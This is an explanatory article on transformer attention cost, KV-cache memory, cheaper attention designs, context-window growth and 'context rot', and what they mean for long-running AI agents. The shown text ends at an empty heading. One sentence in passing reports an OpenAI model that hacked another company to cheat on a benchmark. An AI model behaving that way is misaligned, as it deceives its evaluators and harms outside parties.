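# Quadratic attention cost and limited memory as barriers to long-horizon AI agents

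## The argument and how attention works

Almost all large language models, including those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, use a design called the transformer. The journalist Timothy B. Lee has argued in several essays for the newsletter Understanding AI that this design will hold back AI agents, which are models that pursue a task over many steps with access to files, a web browser and other tools. Transformers need more computation for each additional token of text than for the one before, use long inputs poorly and keep no lasting memory of them. Lee therefore expects them to struggle with work that takes people weeks or months.

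Processing a long input efficiently, using it well, and retaining information from it afterward are separate problems, so solving one may not solve the other two.

### Tokens, context windows and attention

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once. The user's instructions, any documents, the conversation so far and the model's own output must all fit inside it. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had a window of just over 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words according to The Long Context. Google reached one million tokens with Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024, and growth has been slow since, according to Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026* (2025).

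Attention is the operation by which the model draws on earlier tokens. For each token the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The query describes what the token is looking for, the key describes what the token has to offer, and the value holds the information it will pass on. Take the sentence "Maria put the letter in the drawer and locked it." When the model reaches "it", it multiplies the query for "it" by the key of every earlier token and gets a score for each. In a well-trained model "drawer" should score high and "put" low. The model turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

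weight of token i = exp(q·kᵢ/√h) ÷ Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√h)

Here q is the current query, kᵢ is the key of token i, and h is the length of those lists. The model then takes the weighted sum of the values and mixes it into its representation of "it". Each layer does this many times in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. Between rounds of attention, other blocks process each token separately. The blog post *Towards Long-Context Memory* explains that only attention moves information between tokens.

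Running a model has two phases. In prefill, the model reads the whole input in parallel and computes keys and values for every token. In decode, it writes the output one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the software stores them in a key-value (KV) cache instead of recomputing them.

### How the cost grows

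Under full attention, the model compares token number n with all n − 1 tokens before it. The first token needs no comparisons, the second needs one, the third two, and the total for a text of n tokens is

0 + 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1) = n(n − 1)/2

For long texts this is close to n²/2, which is why people call the cost of attention quadratic. (Real systems also compare each token with itself. That adds n to the total and makes no practical difference.)

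Lee calculated the number of attention operations GPT-3 needs per pair of tokens in *Why large language models struggle with long contexts*, a December 2024 essay in Understanding AI. GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 heads each, so every pair requires 96 × 96 = 9,216 operations.

| Tokens | Pairs of tokens | Attention operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 414,720 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 45.6 million |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 4.6 billion |
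| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | about 460 billion |

Lee calls this a back-of-the-envelope estimate. It assumes that every layer uses full attention, although some of GPT-3's layers attend to only part of the text. The important point is that ten times as much text requires a hundred times as many attention operations.

*Context rot* (Lee, 2025) compares full attention to searching a database without an index. In a college job as a web programmer, Lee built a database application that ran well in testing but became very slow with real data because the database had no index. Searching without one is like scanning every page of a history book to find the first mention of Abraham Lincoln. A model with full attention similarly scans its entire context for every token it writes.

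### When the cost matters

Attention is a small part of a transformer's computation when the text is short. For each generated token, attention takes roughly 4 × layers × width × n operations, where width is how many numbers represent a token inside the network and n is the number of tokens in the context. The factor of four comes from one multiplication and one addition per number when the model scores the keys, and the same again when it adds up the values. The rest of the network takes about 2 × parameters operations per token, where parameters is the number of learned numbers in the model, regardless of context length.

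GPT-3 is an old model, but its dimensions are public. It has a width of 12,288 and 175 billion parameters. For each new token, attention therefore takes about 4.7 million operations per token already in the context, while everything else takes 350 billion regardless of context length. The two are equal at around 74,000 tokens. GPT-3's context window was far shorter than that, and even when it was full, attention accounted for less than 3% of the arithmetic. A model of the same shape with a million tokens in context would use more than 13 times as many operations on attention as on everything else.

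People often state the quadratic claim without this qualification. Lee, for example, writes that a session with ten times as many tokens takes about 100 times the computing power. That is right for the attention operations, but the total arithmetic for a GPT-3-sized model grows more slowly. It increases about 10.6 times when the context goes from 1,000 tokens to 10,000, and about 46 times when it goes from 100,000 to a million. The quadratic term starts to dominate only at the context lengths that long-running agents would need.

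Google charged twice as much per token for Gemini 1.5 Pro once the context passed 128,000 tokens, and Understanding AI suggests that attention is probably the reason. At that length, the GPT-3 formula gives about 2.7 times as much compute per token as for a short context, which roughly matches the price increase. Google has not published Gemini's dimensions, so the match could be a coincidence.

Arithmetic is also not the only expense. The KV cache takes up memory:

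cache size = 2 × layers × KV heads × head size × bytes per number × n

The factor of 2 is included because the cache holds both a key and a value. Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, has 80 layers, 8 KV heads, a head size of 128 and two bytes per number, so its cache takes 327,680 bytes per token, or about 84 GB for 256,000 tokens. Understanding AI reports an estimate of 80 GB from AI21, an Israeli company that sells a rival design with a much smaller cache. AI21 has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the calculation supports its estimate. An Nvidia H100, the standard data-center chip of the time, had 80 GB of memory in total.

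The cache grows linearly with the length of the text, not quadratically, but it still causes two problems. Each conversation needs its own cache, whereas all users of a model can share one copy of its parameters. The chip also has to reread the cache for every token it generates during decode, so it can easily spend more time moving data than calculating.

### Why transformers won anyway

Earlier language models did not have this problem. Recurrent neural networks, a popular choice in the early 2010s, read one word at a time and after each word updated a hidden state, a fixed-size list of numbers representing everything read so far. Such a network used about as much computation on its millionth token as on its first. But the hidden state could lose information about earlier words, such as an important word at the start of a long sentence. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, KyungHyun Cho and Yoshua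 Bengio reduced this loss by adding an attention mechanism that let the network look back at earlier words. Three years later, "Attention Is All You Need", a paper by a team at Google, introduced the transformer, which kept attention and dropped recurrence.

Transformers won out over recurrent networks because they make better use of hardware. A graphics processing unit (GPU) has thousands of small cores that work in parallel, and a recurrent network leaves most of them idle because it must finish one word before starting the next. A transformer can process all the words of a training text at once. Understanding AI explains that, given enough cores, the speedup is proportional to the length of the text. Training a recurrent network on many documents at once would not have closed the gap, because training requires the intermediate results of every step, and for a large model these fill the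 GPU's memory after a few documents. Transformers avoided this bottleneck, and the leading language models grew from hundreds of millions of parameters in 2018 to hundreds of billions by 2020.

The advantage applies to training and prefill but not to decode, where a transformer generates one token at a time, as a recurrent network does, and each token takes more computation than the last. An agent that works for days does a great deal of decoding.

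### Lee's argument, premise by premise

Lee makes the case in three essays, dated December 2024, November 2025 and May 2026. The last is titled *I don't think we are close to "AI scientists"*.

1. **The cost of attention grows quadratically with the length of the context.** This is the subject of the December 2024 essay, and Lee repeats it in November 2025.
2. **Models use long contexts badly.** The November 2025 essay adds this premise under the name "context rot": performance declines as the context fills, and declines faster on harder questions.
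3. **Long work needs far more information than a window holds.** All three essays touch on this. In Understanding AI the examples are a lawyer with hundreds of thousands of emails to review and an engineer with thousands of hours of factory footage. In May 2026 Lee recalls a 2010 internship at Google, where adding one column to a database took a few lines of code and weeks of reading.
4. **Notes and retrieval cannot replace lasting memory.** Retrieval means searching an outside store and putting only the relevant passages into the context. Lee doubted in December 2024 that such searches would reliably find the right documents. The May 2026 essay goes further and holds that an agent's hunches, which it cannot put into words, do not survive in its notes.

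Therefore today's transformers will fall short on long-horizon work.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. If an agent can write good notes and find them again, it never needs its whole history in the context window, so the compute required for a very long context and the model's poor performance with one matter much less.

The third premise is only loosely supported. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had said that a context of 100 million words was feasible and was roughly what a person hears in a lifetime. Lee replies that this is too low, because adults speak about 15,000 words a day, or some 400 million over a lifetime, and everything they hear, read and see would bring the total to more than a billion tokens. But a lifetime is the wrong measure for a three-month project. If a person hears as many words as they speak, three months of talk comes to under four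 million tokens, which would fill a few of today's context windows rather than a thousand. The lawyer's emails are better evidence, as is the Google internship, where the difficulty was learning an unfamiliar system.

Quadratic growth makes longer tasks increasingly expensive for transformers, but it doesn't impose a maximum length. Lee grants that Anthropic could build a window of 100 million tokens, "though using it might be stupendously expensive". With Llama 3.1 70B's cache, a single session of that length would take about 33 terabytes, the memory of some 400 H100s. Second Thoughts' *Why We Won't Achieve AGI Until Memory Is A Core Architectural Component* comes closer to claiming a hard limit. It argues that AGI (artificial general intelligence), roughly a system that matches people across the whole range of mental work, will require a long-term memory as deeply built in as attention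 is now.

Lee's own claim is weaker and hedged. In December 2024 Lee was "pretty confident" that scaling up transformers "isn't going to be a solution on its own". In November 2025 Lee challenged a forecast based on work by METR, a research organization. METR measures an AI model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Time horizons had been doubling every several months, and people were extrapolating the trend to tasks that take weeks and then months. Lee accepted that the trend had "some room to run" but suspected that it would meet the limits of attention "relatively soon". In Lee's view, techniques for trimming the context would only mitigate the problem, and developers "may have to fundamentally rethink how LLMs work".

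Lee's May 2026 essay mentions the compute that attention requires only in passing. Its main complaint is now that a model stops learning when its training ends. Lee concedes that an agent working from notes could run through thousands of rounds of reading, acting and writing, and might make headway even on fairly hard problems, but predicts that people will have to do the deep thinking "for at least the next few years". More efficient attention would do much to address the first essay's objection but little to address this one.

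Different evidence would count against the two versions. Suppose an ordinary transformer with a file system and a search tool finished a research project that would take a person three months. This would not contradict the December 2024 claim, since the transformer had not done the work on its own, but it would count against the May 2026 essay's claim that files cannot store what such work requires.

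At the end of 2025, Lee's colleague Kai Williams drew a more testable forecast from the argument, giving 80% odds that the context windows of leading models would stay around one million tokens through 2026. Williams gave two reasons in Understanding AI: larger windows run into the limits of the transformer, as Lee argued, and smaller windows are cheaper and work just as well for most tasks. Because the second reason alone could keep windows from growing, a correct forecast would not tell us much about Lee's argument.

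Lee's posts in the Understanding AI archive from June to early August 2026 cover other subjects, such as export bans, model licensing, image understanding and an OpenAI model that hacked another company to cheat on a benchmark.

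## Cheaper attention and what it gives up

Lee's first premise, that the cost of attention grows quadratically, is true of full attention. But several of the leading open-weight models of 2026 (which anyone can download) use full attention in only a quarter of their layers, or in none. The alternatives affect this growth differently. In the table, n is the length of the text, w is the window size, and k is a fixed number of selected tokens.

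| Method | What each new token draws on | Attention work for the whole text | Memory of earlier text |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention, ring attention | all earlier tokens | proportional to n² | grows with n |
| Sliding window | the last w tokens | proportional to n × w | fixed |
| Sparse attention | k selected tokens, after a cheap scan | n × k, plus a small n² term | grows with n |
| Linear attention, Mamba | a state of fixed size | proportional to n | fixed |
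| 3:1 hybrid | a fixed state in three layers, all tokens in the fourth | about a quarter of the n² term | grows a quarter as fast |

### The same calculation, done faster

A GPU calculates on data in a small, fast memory beside its cores, and fetching that data from the larger, slower memory can take longer than the arithmetic. FlashAttention, by the Princeton computer scientist Tri Dao and collaborators, orders the work so that the GPU fetches data from the slower memory less often. Ring attention gives each of many GPUs one block of the text, and each GPU passes its keys to the next in a ring until every query has been compared with every key. According to Understanding AI, this allows larger context windows but does not reduce the work in any individual calculation. With either method, computation still grows quadratically with the length of the text.

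### Fewer comparisons

The simplest way to make fewer comparisons is a sliding window. In *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) gives the example of Trinity Large, in which most layers attend to only the last 4,096 tokens. Older information can still travel forward indirectly, by up to one window per layer, but in practice it travels much less far. Trinity therefore has one layer that attends to the whole text for every three that use the window.

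The Chinese lab DeepSeek lets the model choose which tokens to look at. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), each layer handles a new token t in three steps:

1. A small component called the indexer gives every earlier token s a score, I(t,s) = Σⱼ wⱼ · max(0, qⱼ·kₛ). It has its own queries, keys and weights, separate from those of the main attention.
2. The layer keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores.
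3. It runs ordinary attention on those tokens and ignores the rest.

With 128,000 tokens in context, the main attention reads about one token in 62. To train the indexer, DeepSeek froze a finished model with full attention and taught the indexer to predict where that model's attention went. It then switched on the selection and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens. DeepSeek found no substantial loss compared with the original model, and the sparse version scored four points higher on AA-LCR, an independent test of reasoning over long documents. The comparison is fairly clean because the two models share most of their training, but it only covers contexts up to 128,000 tokens.

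The quadratic term remains because the indexer scores every earlier token in every layer. Each score takes little compute, since the indexer has few heads and uses low-precision arithmetic. But *IndexCache* (2026) reports that at long context lengths the scores add up to a significant share of attention compute.

DeepSeek has since reduced this term further. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), some layers merge small groups of neighboring tokens into single entries before scoring them, and other layers merge much larger groups and attend to all the results. At one million tokens, the larger V4 model needs 27% of V3.2's compute per token and 10% of its KV cache. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) narrows the search in the second half of the network, where the first indexer scans the whole text and picks a pool of candidates, for example 16,384 positions, and later indexers search only that pool. Generating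 a token then takes a quarter more compute with a million tokens in context than with 4,000, by DeepSeek's count, which treats a four-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one. If that increase is linear, the compute that depends on context length would not equal the rest until about four million tokens, compared with around 74,000 for GPT-3.

The memory savings are even larger. V4.1-Flash's main cache takes 890 bytes per token, against 327,680 for Llama 3.1 70B. At that rate, the 100-million-token window that Lee thought might be ruinously expensive would take 89 GB, a little more than one H100 holds, instead of 33 terabytes. Compute would be a bigger problem. If the same linear trend continued, each generated token would take about 26 times as much compute as in a short context. V4.1-Flash supports only one million tokens, so these figures cover only memory and compute, and don't show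 whether a model could make good use of so much text.

### A state of fixed size

Linear attention does away with the growing cache. In full attention, the exponential in the formula for the weights ties each key to the current query, so the model has to go back to every key for every new token. Without the exponential and the normalization, the output is Σ vᵢ(kᵢ·q), which equals (Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ)q. The sum in parentheses does not depend on the query. The model can therefore keep it as a single matrix, S, and update it after each token:

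S ← S + v kᵀ

output = S q

The computation per token stays constant, as in the older recurrent networks. S works like a lookup table. Multiplying it by a key returns the value stored under that key. But all the entries share one matrix, so they can interfere with each other. If a meeting in the text moves from Monday to Thursday, the simple update adds Thursday without removing Monday, and the lookup returns a blend of the two.

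Newer designs use the delta rule instead:

S ← S − β(S k − v)kᵀ

Here S k is the value currently stored under the key, and β sets how much of it to replace. If β is 1 and the key has length 1, a lookup after the update returns exactly v, so Thursday replaces Monday.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released in July 2026, combines this rule with gates that let each channel of the memory fade at its own rate, as the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis explains in *Kimi K3* (2026). Of the model's 93 layers, 69 update fixed-size states and 24 apply full attention to the entire text, with one full-attention layer after every three of the others. Since those 24 layers still compare every token with every other, K3's attention cost remains quadratic, at about a quarter of what it would be if every layer used full attention. K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, replaced the 24 layers with DeepSeek's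 sparse attention, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

Mamba, a state-space model that Dao and Albert Gu introduced in December 2023, also keeps a fixed-size state but updates it with a learned filter.

### What a fixed state loses

A fixed state cannot hold arbitrary detail from an unlimited text, and a counting argument shows why. A state of b bits can take 2ᵇ different values, while a vocabulary of V tokens allows Vⁿ different texts of length n. Once Vⁿ exceeds 2ᵇ, at least two texts leave the model in the same state. It will continue both in the same way, so it cannot repeat both correctly. Exact copying of any text therefore requires

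b ≥ n × log₂V

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit of this kind, and also that a two-layer transformer can copy text whose length is exponential in the model's size. In the paper's experiments, transformers learned to copy more efficiently than state-space models, and pretrained transformers were much better at retrieving information from their context.

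The bound leaves room for long inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a million random tokens take about 2 megabytes, and the combined states of a large model can be larger than that. Interference between stored items begins much earlier. A matrix with 128 columns can return arbitrary exact values for at most 128 linearly independent keys, and beyond that, storing one item disturbs others. Ordinary prose is far more predictable than random tokens, so a summary is often enough. An agent's work requires more precision, because one wrong character in a file path or variable name can break a program.

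Chen and colleagues (2025), in *L²M*, studied natural text instead of random strings. They estimated that the information one stretch of text carries about the next grows as a power of the stretch's length. They argue that a model's store of the past must grow at least that fast to handle ever longer texts. A KV cache meets this condition, but a fixed-size state eventually becomes too small. Since the exponent they found is below one, a store that grows more slowly than the text could also meet the condition. The condition only concerns capacity, so a model can meet it and still use its context badly.

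Experiments favor mixing the two kinds of layer. In June 2024, Dao, Gu and researchers at Nvidia compared models of about 8 billion parameters. According to Understanding AI, pure Mamba models matched transformers on a number of tasks but were worse at recalling information from the context. A hybrid of 24 Mamba layers and four attention layers beat both pure designs. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reported that a 3:1 hybrid outperformed full attention under an identical training recipe, with up to 75% less KV cache and six times the decoding speed at a million tokens. Moonshot was testing its own design, on a model of 48 billion parameters. But Alibaba, a competitor, adopted the 3:1 design for its main Qwen3.5 line in February 2026, after first offering it as an alternative to its full-attention models, and it had little reason to do so unless the quality held up.

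Lee predicted growing interest in such designs in a December 2024 essay. Their spread supports Lee's view that scaling up ordinary transformers would not be enough, and it also weakens premise 1 as an argument against the agents people are now building.

### Whether exact attention can be cheap

All these methods change what the model computes. Computing full attention in much less than quadratic time is probably impossible in the worst case. *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (Alman and Song, 2023) proved that no algorithm can do it to high precision in time n^(2−ε), for any fixed ε above zero, once the numbers in the queries and keys reach about the square root of log n in size. Below that size, the paper gives an algorithm that takes nearly linear time.

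The impossibility half of the proof assumes the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is about the difficulty of satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables meets a list of constraints. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis is that no algorithm does substantially better once each constraint may involve many variables: for every ε > 0, there is a constraint size k at which no algorithm runs in time 2^((1−ε)n). The hypothesis is unproven, and proving it would also prove that P ≠ NP. A fast enough satisfiability algorithm would refute it and remove the basis for the lower bound.

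Even if the hypothesis is true, the theorem leaves a lot of room for faster attention methods. It covers the hardest possible inputs, and the text an agent reads may be much easier. It also applies only to high-precision answers, whereas DeepSeek's models do well while ignoring most tokens. And it doesn't show that a language model needs full attention.

### Evidence from response times

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the architecture of their leading models, so in 2026 the research organization Epoch AI tried to learn about it from how long the models take to start answering. OpenAI charges double for input to its GPT-5.6 models once a request passes 272,000 tokens, while Anthropic's price per token stays flat. Epoch AI wanted to know whether response times differed similarly.

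The test sent 262 requests to four models, with prompts of roughly 50,000 to 900,000 tokens taken from Project Gutenberg books. Each prompt told the model to reply only "OK", with reasoning turned off, so most of the delay on long prompts should come from prefill. A fresh 16-digit number near the start kept the provider from reusing earlier work on the text after it. Epoch AI shuffled the order of prompt lengths, so that a busy hour would not affect only the long ones, and then fitted a curve to each model:

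seconds to first token = α + βx + γx²

where x is the prompt length in millions of tokens. A clearly positive γ suggests quadratic attention. Epoch AI later ran the test on GPT-6 Astra as well. The intervals below come from a separate fit that limits the influence of outliers.

| Model | β (linear) | γ (quadratic) | 95% interval for γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.54 | 8.03 | 6.82 to 9.12 |
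| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.57 | 10.42 | 8.97 to 13.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.48 | 11.63 | 8.62 to 16.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13.12 | −0.21 | −1.22 to 1.29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 20.36 | 1.58 | −6.30 to 9.70 |

The GPT models show a clear quadratic term, and Sonnet 5 is close to linear. Two other statistical methods, which treat delays from busy servers differently, showed the same pattern. Epoch AI describes Opus 5 as close to linear too, but the data for that model are much noisier, and the interval is wide enough to include a quadratic term as large as Terra's.

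Terra's quadratic term overtakes its linear term where 8.03x² = 5.54x, at x ≈ 0.69, or about 690,000 tokens. For Sol, this happens at 1.11 million tokens, just beyond its context window. A quadratic term does not necessarily make a model slow. By these fits, Terra responds faster than Sonnet 5 up to about 900,000 tokens, which is almost the entire measured range. The difference in scaling would matter more in longer windows. At ten million tokens, adding another 10,000 would delay Terra's response by 1.66 seconds and Sonnet 5's by 0.13 seconds, although Epoch AI presents this as a stress test, not a forecast.

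OpenAI's quadratic term may be shrinking. GPT-6.1 Sol's quadratic coefficient is 4.77, 59% below GPT-6 Sol's 11.70. The newer model takes a second longer at 50,000 tokens but is 2.3 seconds faster at 850,000. This is consistent with a move to attention that takes less compute but adds some fixed overhead, though new hardware or serving software could also explain it. All of the study's conclusions about architecture call for similar caution because they are inferred from response times, which include uploading, routing and queueing.

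The study also covers only prefill. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on decode, using logs of 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Claude's median output speed stayed at 50 to 54 tokens per second through most of its range of context lengths and fell to about 43 near 740,000 tokens. Codex slowed sooner, from about 43 tokens per second in short contexts to 29 near 185,000 tokens. Speeds varied widely at every length, so context length explains only part of the difference, but the pattern agrees with Epoch AI's.

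### Paying to reread

Agents have a second quadratic cost, which would remain even if every token cost the same to process. Each step of an agent's work is a separate call to the model. After a tool returns a result, the agent's software adds it to the history and sends the whole history back. If the context grows by s tokens per call, then m calls read

s + 2s + … + ms = s × m(m + 1)/2

tokens in total. Twenty calls that each add 10,000 tokens end with a context of 200,000, but the model has read 2.1 million.

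Providers reduce this expense with prompt caching. They store the KV cache from one call, load it for the next, and charge about a tenth of the normal price for the reused part. The table uses input prices of $5 per million new tokens and $0.50 per million cached ones, which vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, gives for Claude Opus 5. It excludes output tokens and the surcharge for writing to the cache.

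| Calls | Final context | Tokens read in total | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200,000 | 2.1 million | $10.50 | $1.95 |
| 40 | 400,000 | 8.2 million | $41.00 | $5.90 |
| 80 | 800,000 | 32.4 million | $162.00 | $19.80 |

Caching makes the longest session about eight times cheaper, but the cost still grows quadratically. The charge for rereading alone rises from $0.95 at 20 calls to $15.80 at 80.

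Rereading is already the largest expense. Zhu and colleagues estimated from list prices that reread context made up 59.5% of the cost of their sessions, new input 29.2% and the model's own output 11.2%. In the median step, the model reread about 119,000 tokens, took in 875 new ones and wrote 214. If the reread tokens had been billed at full price, the total cost would have been roughly six times as high. The cache sometimes fails, mostly when a person pauses long enough for the provider to delete it. Because of these misses, the models processed 3.8 times as many tokens from scratch as were new.

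These were the researchers' own sessions, and most were short. The median session cost 61 cents, while one in a hundred cost more than $178. An agent that worked alone for weeks would have fewer pauses for a human but take far more steps. Coding sessions in AgentX, a separate benchmark, look similar, with a median of 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens, according to vLLM.

In principle, a model with only a fixed-size state could avoid most of this cost by saving the state after each call and resuming from it, however long the history. Hybrids get only part of this benefit, because their full-attention layers still need a growing cache and a saved state is useful only if it comes from exactly the point where the old and new prompts diverge. SemiAnalysis explains that vLLM therefore saves a state for Kimi K3 every 32,000 tokens and at the end of each prompt, so even the fixed-state layers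 need more memory as the conversation grows.

The other way to limit rereading is to keep the history short. By default, Codex replaces the history with a summary before it reaches 272,000 tokens, although the GPT-5.6 models accept 1.05 million. Claude Code lets the context grow to a million tokens. Epoch AI calculates that a single Opus 5 call with 900,000 cached tokens costs 45 cents before the model reads or writes anything new.

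## Larger context windows and how well models use them

More efficient attention makes long contexts practical, but an agent benefits only if the model can find and use the information in them. Lee's second premise is that models do this badly. The amount of text a model can use reliably may be much smaller than its advertised context window, and in 2025 it was often smaller by a factor of a hundred or more.

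### Growth, then a plateau

| Date | Model | Context window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | leading models | 4,096 |
| June 2023 | GPT-4, standard and large versions | 8,000 and 32,000 |
| July 2023 | Claude 2 | 100,000 |
| November 2023 | Claude 2.1 | 200,000 |
| February 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 million |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, wider release | 2 million |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout | 10 million |
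| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 1.05 million |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 million |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1.05 million |

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the longest context windows had grown about 30-fold a year since mid-2023. At that rate, a window of one million tokens in early 2024 would have grown to 900 million by early 2026, but the leading models still accept about a million. The estimate also depended heavily on one model, Llama 4 Scout. From June 2023, when GPT-4 accepted 32,000 tokens, to April 2025, the longest window grew about 24-fold a year with Scout included and about tenfold a year without it.

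The newest models still have context windows of about one million tokens. GPT-6 Astra accepts at most 922,000 tokens of input because its window must also hold the output, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* model page. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists a window of one million tokens, and the *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists lower prices and higher scores but no larger window. All the Gemini 4 models accept 1,048,576 tokens, according to the third-party guide AI Toolbox. Kai Williams's forecast that leading windows would stay near one million tokens through 2026 has therefore held into December.

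Google's *What is a long context window?* reports that the company tested 10 million tokens in research in 2024. According to Epoch AI, Google decided not to release that version because of its cost. FutureSearch's *What maximum INPUT context window will Gemini 3.5 Pro officially advertise* (2026) recounts that Google later promised two million tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro but stayed at one million. Cost probably explains part of the plateau, but it can't easily explain all of it. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash also stops at one million tokens, even though generating each token at that length takes only a quarter more compute than in a short context.

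### Usable length

Epoch AI also estimated how much input models could actually use. Using two long-context benchmarks, it calculated the input length at which each model reached 80% accuracy. Among the top models, this length rose more than 250-fold in nine months.

| Model | Released | Context window | Length at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024 | 2 million | 6,900 |
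| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 10 million | 460 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 1 million | 2,400 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 200,000 | 126,000 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 200,000 | 2,500 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 1 million | 877,000 |

Scout had the largest window but the shortest usable length in this table, so it is a weak exception to the plateau. The exact multiple is somewhat uncertain. Usable length increased 128-fold from the best model of September 2024 to the best of June 2025, but two entries for the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro differ ninefold. Even by the lower figure, usable length was growing fast while advertised length had almost stopped growing.

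### How far windows could go

Dario Amodei and Lee agree that Anthropic could build a window of about 100 million tokens, but Lee doubts that it would be affordable to use or large enough. Besides the comparison with a human lifetime, Lee points out that AI companies want to exceed human performance, which could take even more context.

Epoch AI calculates that an agent recording its screen twice a second, at 250 tokens per image, would fill a million-token window in 33 minutes. Ten million tokens would last about five and a half hours, and ten billion about 230 days. Text takes far fewer tokens. Epoch AI guesses that a person at work reads 30,000 tokens a day and thinks another 60,000, which it rounds up to 100,000. Three months of that comes to nine million tokens, while three months of screen recording at eight hours per working day would take around 900 million. A window ten times today's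 might therefore hold a written record of a three-month project, but a visual record would need a window nearly a thousand times today's.

Epoch AI suggests that with a larger context window, an agent could learn on the job by keeping its past work in context, with no change to its parameters. Longer contexts would also let developers train models on longer tasks. Besides cost, Epoch AI names a slower research cycle as an obstacle, because when training tasks last weeks, researchers wait weeks to learn whether a new method works. A larger window is also of little use if the model goes off course before filling it. In Vending Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, models sometimes did this and lost large sums well before their windows were full.

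### Needle tests and harder versions

In June 2025 a commenter on the forum Hacker News named this kind of decline "context rot". Researchers had been measuring it since at least November 2023, when Greg Kamradt ran the needle-in-a-haystack test on GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1. Kamradt hid one sentence, the needle, at a random point in a long document. It said that the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day, and Kamradt asked each model what the best thing to do there was. Both models did worse as the document grew, especially when the needle was near the middle. Scores were much better by March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3, and Google Cloud's *Long context* now advertises retrieval above 99% for Gemini.

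The test is easy because the question repeats the needle's words and nothing else in the document resembles an answer, so a model can pass by matching words. NoLiMa, which researchers at Adobe published in February 2025, removes that shortcut. Its needle might be "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House", and the question "Which character has been to Dresden?" To answer, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. With 32,000 tokens of text around the needle, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99% to 70%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 88% to 30% and Llama 4 Scout's from 82% to 22%. Scores dropped further when the question named the state of Saxony instead of Dresden, which takes one more step of inference. Developers have since replaced these models several times.

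*Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025), a study for the startup Chroma, criticizes NoLiMa for testing world knowledge and reading at the same time. This does not explain the drop, since a model's knowledge of where the opera house is does not change with the length of the prompt. But the Chroma study isolated the effect of length better by running 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, on tasks that stayed the same while the amount of surrounding text grew.

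One question was about the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate. The researchers wrote eight needles that answered it, some worded closely to the question and others more loosely. In short inputs, the models handled even the loosely worded needles well. As the input grew, accuracy fell for both kinds, but faster for the loosely worded ones. The needle's position made no notable difference, so the weakness in the middle of the input that Kamradt saw in 2023 did not reappear on this task.

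The team then added distractors, sentences that resemble the answer but are wrong, such as advice from a college professor instead of a classmate. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the effect was larger in longer inputs. Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. Chroma sells a database for retrieval, so it benefits if people distrust long contexts, but it published the code to repeat the experiments.

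### Giving up in long searches

In all of these tests, the model receives a finished document, whereas an agent builds up its own context, including its mistakes. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied four open-weight models (GLM-4.7, GLM-5.0, Qwen3.5 and MiniMax-M2.5) on questions that take dozens of web searches to answer. As the searches grew longer, the models increasingly gave up or offered a wrong answer they expressed doubt about, long before their windows of 200,000 to 256,000 tokens were full. GLM-4.7 ended 58% of its runs on the BrowseComp benchmark this way. Telling it to keep searching made almost no difference.

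Harder questions lead to longer searches, so a link between length and failure could reflect difficulty. To check this, Xia and colleagues looked at questions that the model answered correctly in at least four attempts out of five, and found the same kinds of failure. They also labeled each step of GLM-4.7's searches by whether the model was making progress. Searches with more fruitless steps were more likely to fail than others of similar length, and longer searches generally did worse than shorter ones with a similar share of fruitless steps.

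The most direct evidence comes from changing the context itself. When the software deleted older search results and kept only the last three rounds, GLM-4.7's accuracy on a related benchmark rose from 65.6% to 80.2%. The model also made nearly twice as many tool calls, so part of the gain comes from searching longer. Xia and colleagues attribute the improvement to this persistence, arguing that the model keeps going when it sees fewer traces of failure. They left out closed models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 because the providers conceal the reasoning the analysis needed. The result may not apply to those models, and it is even less likely to apply to later ones.

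### How much of the decline remains

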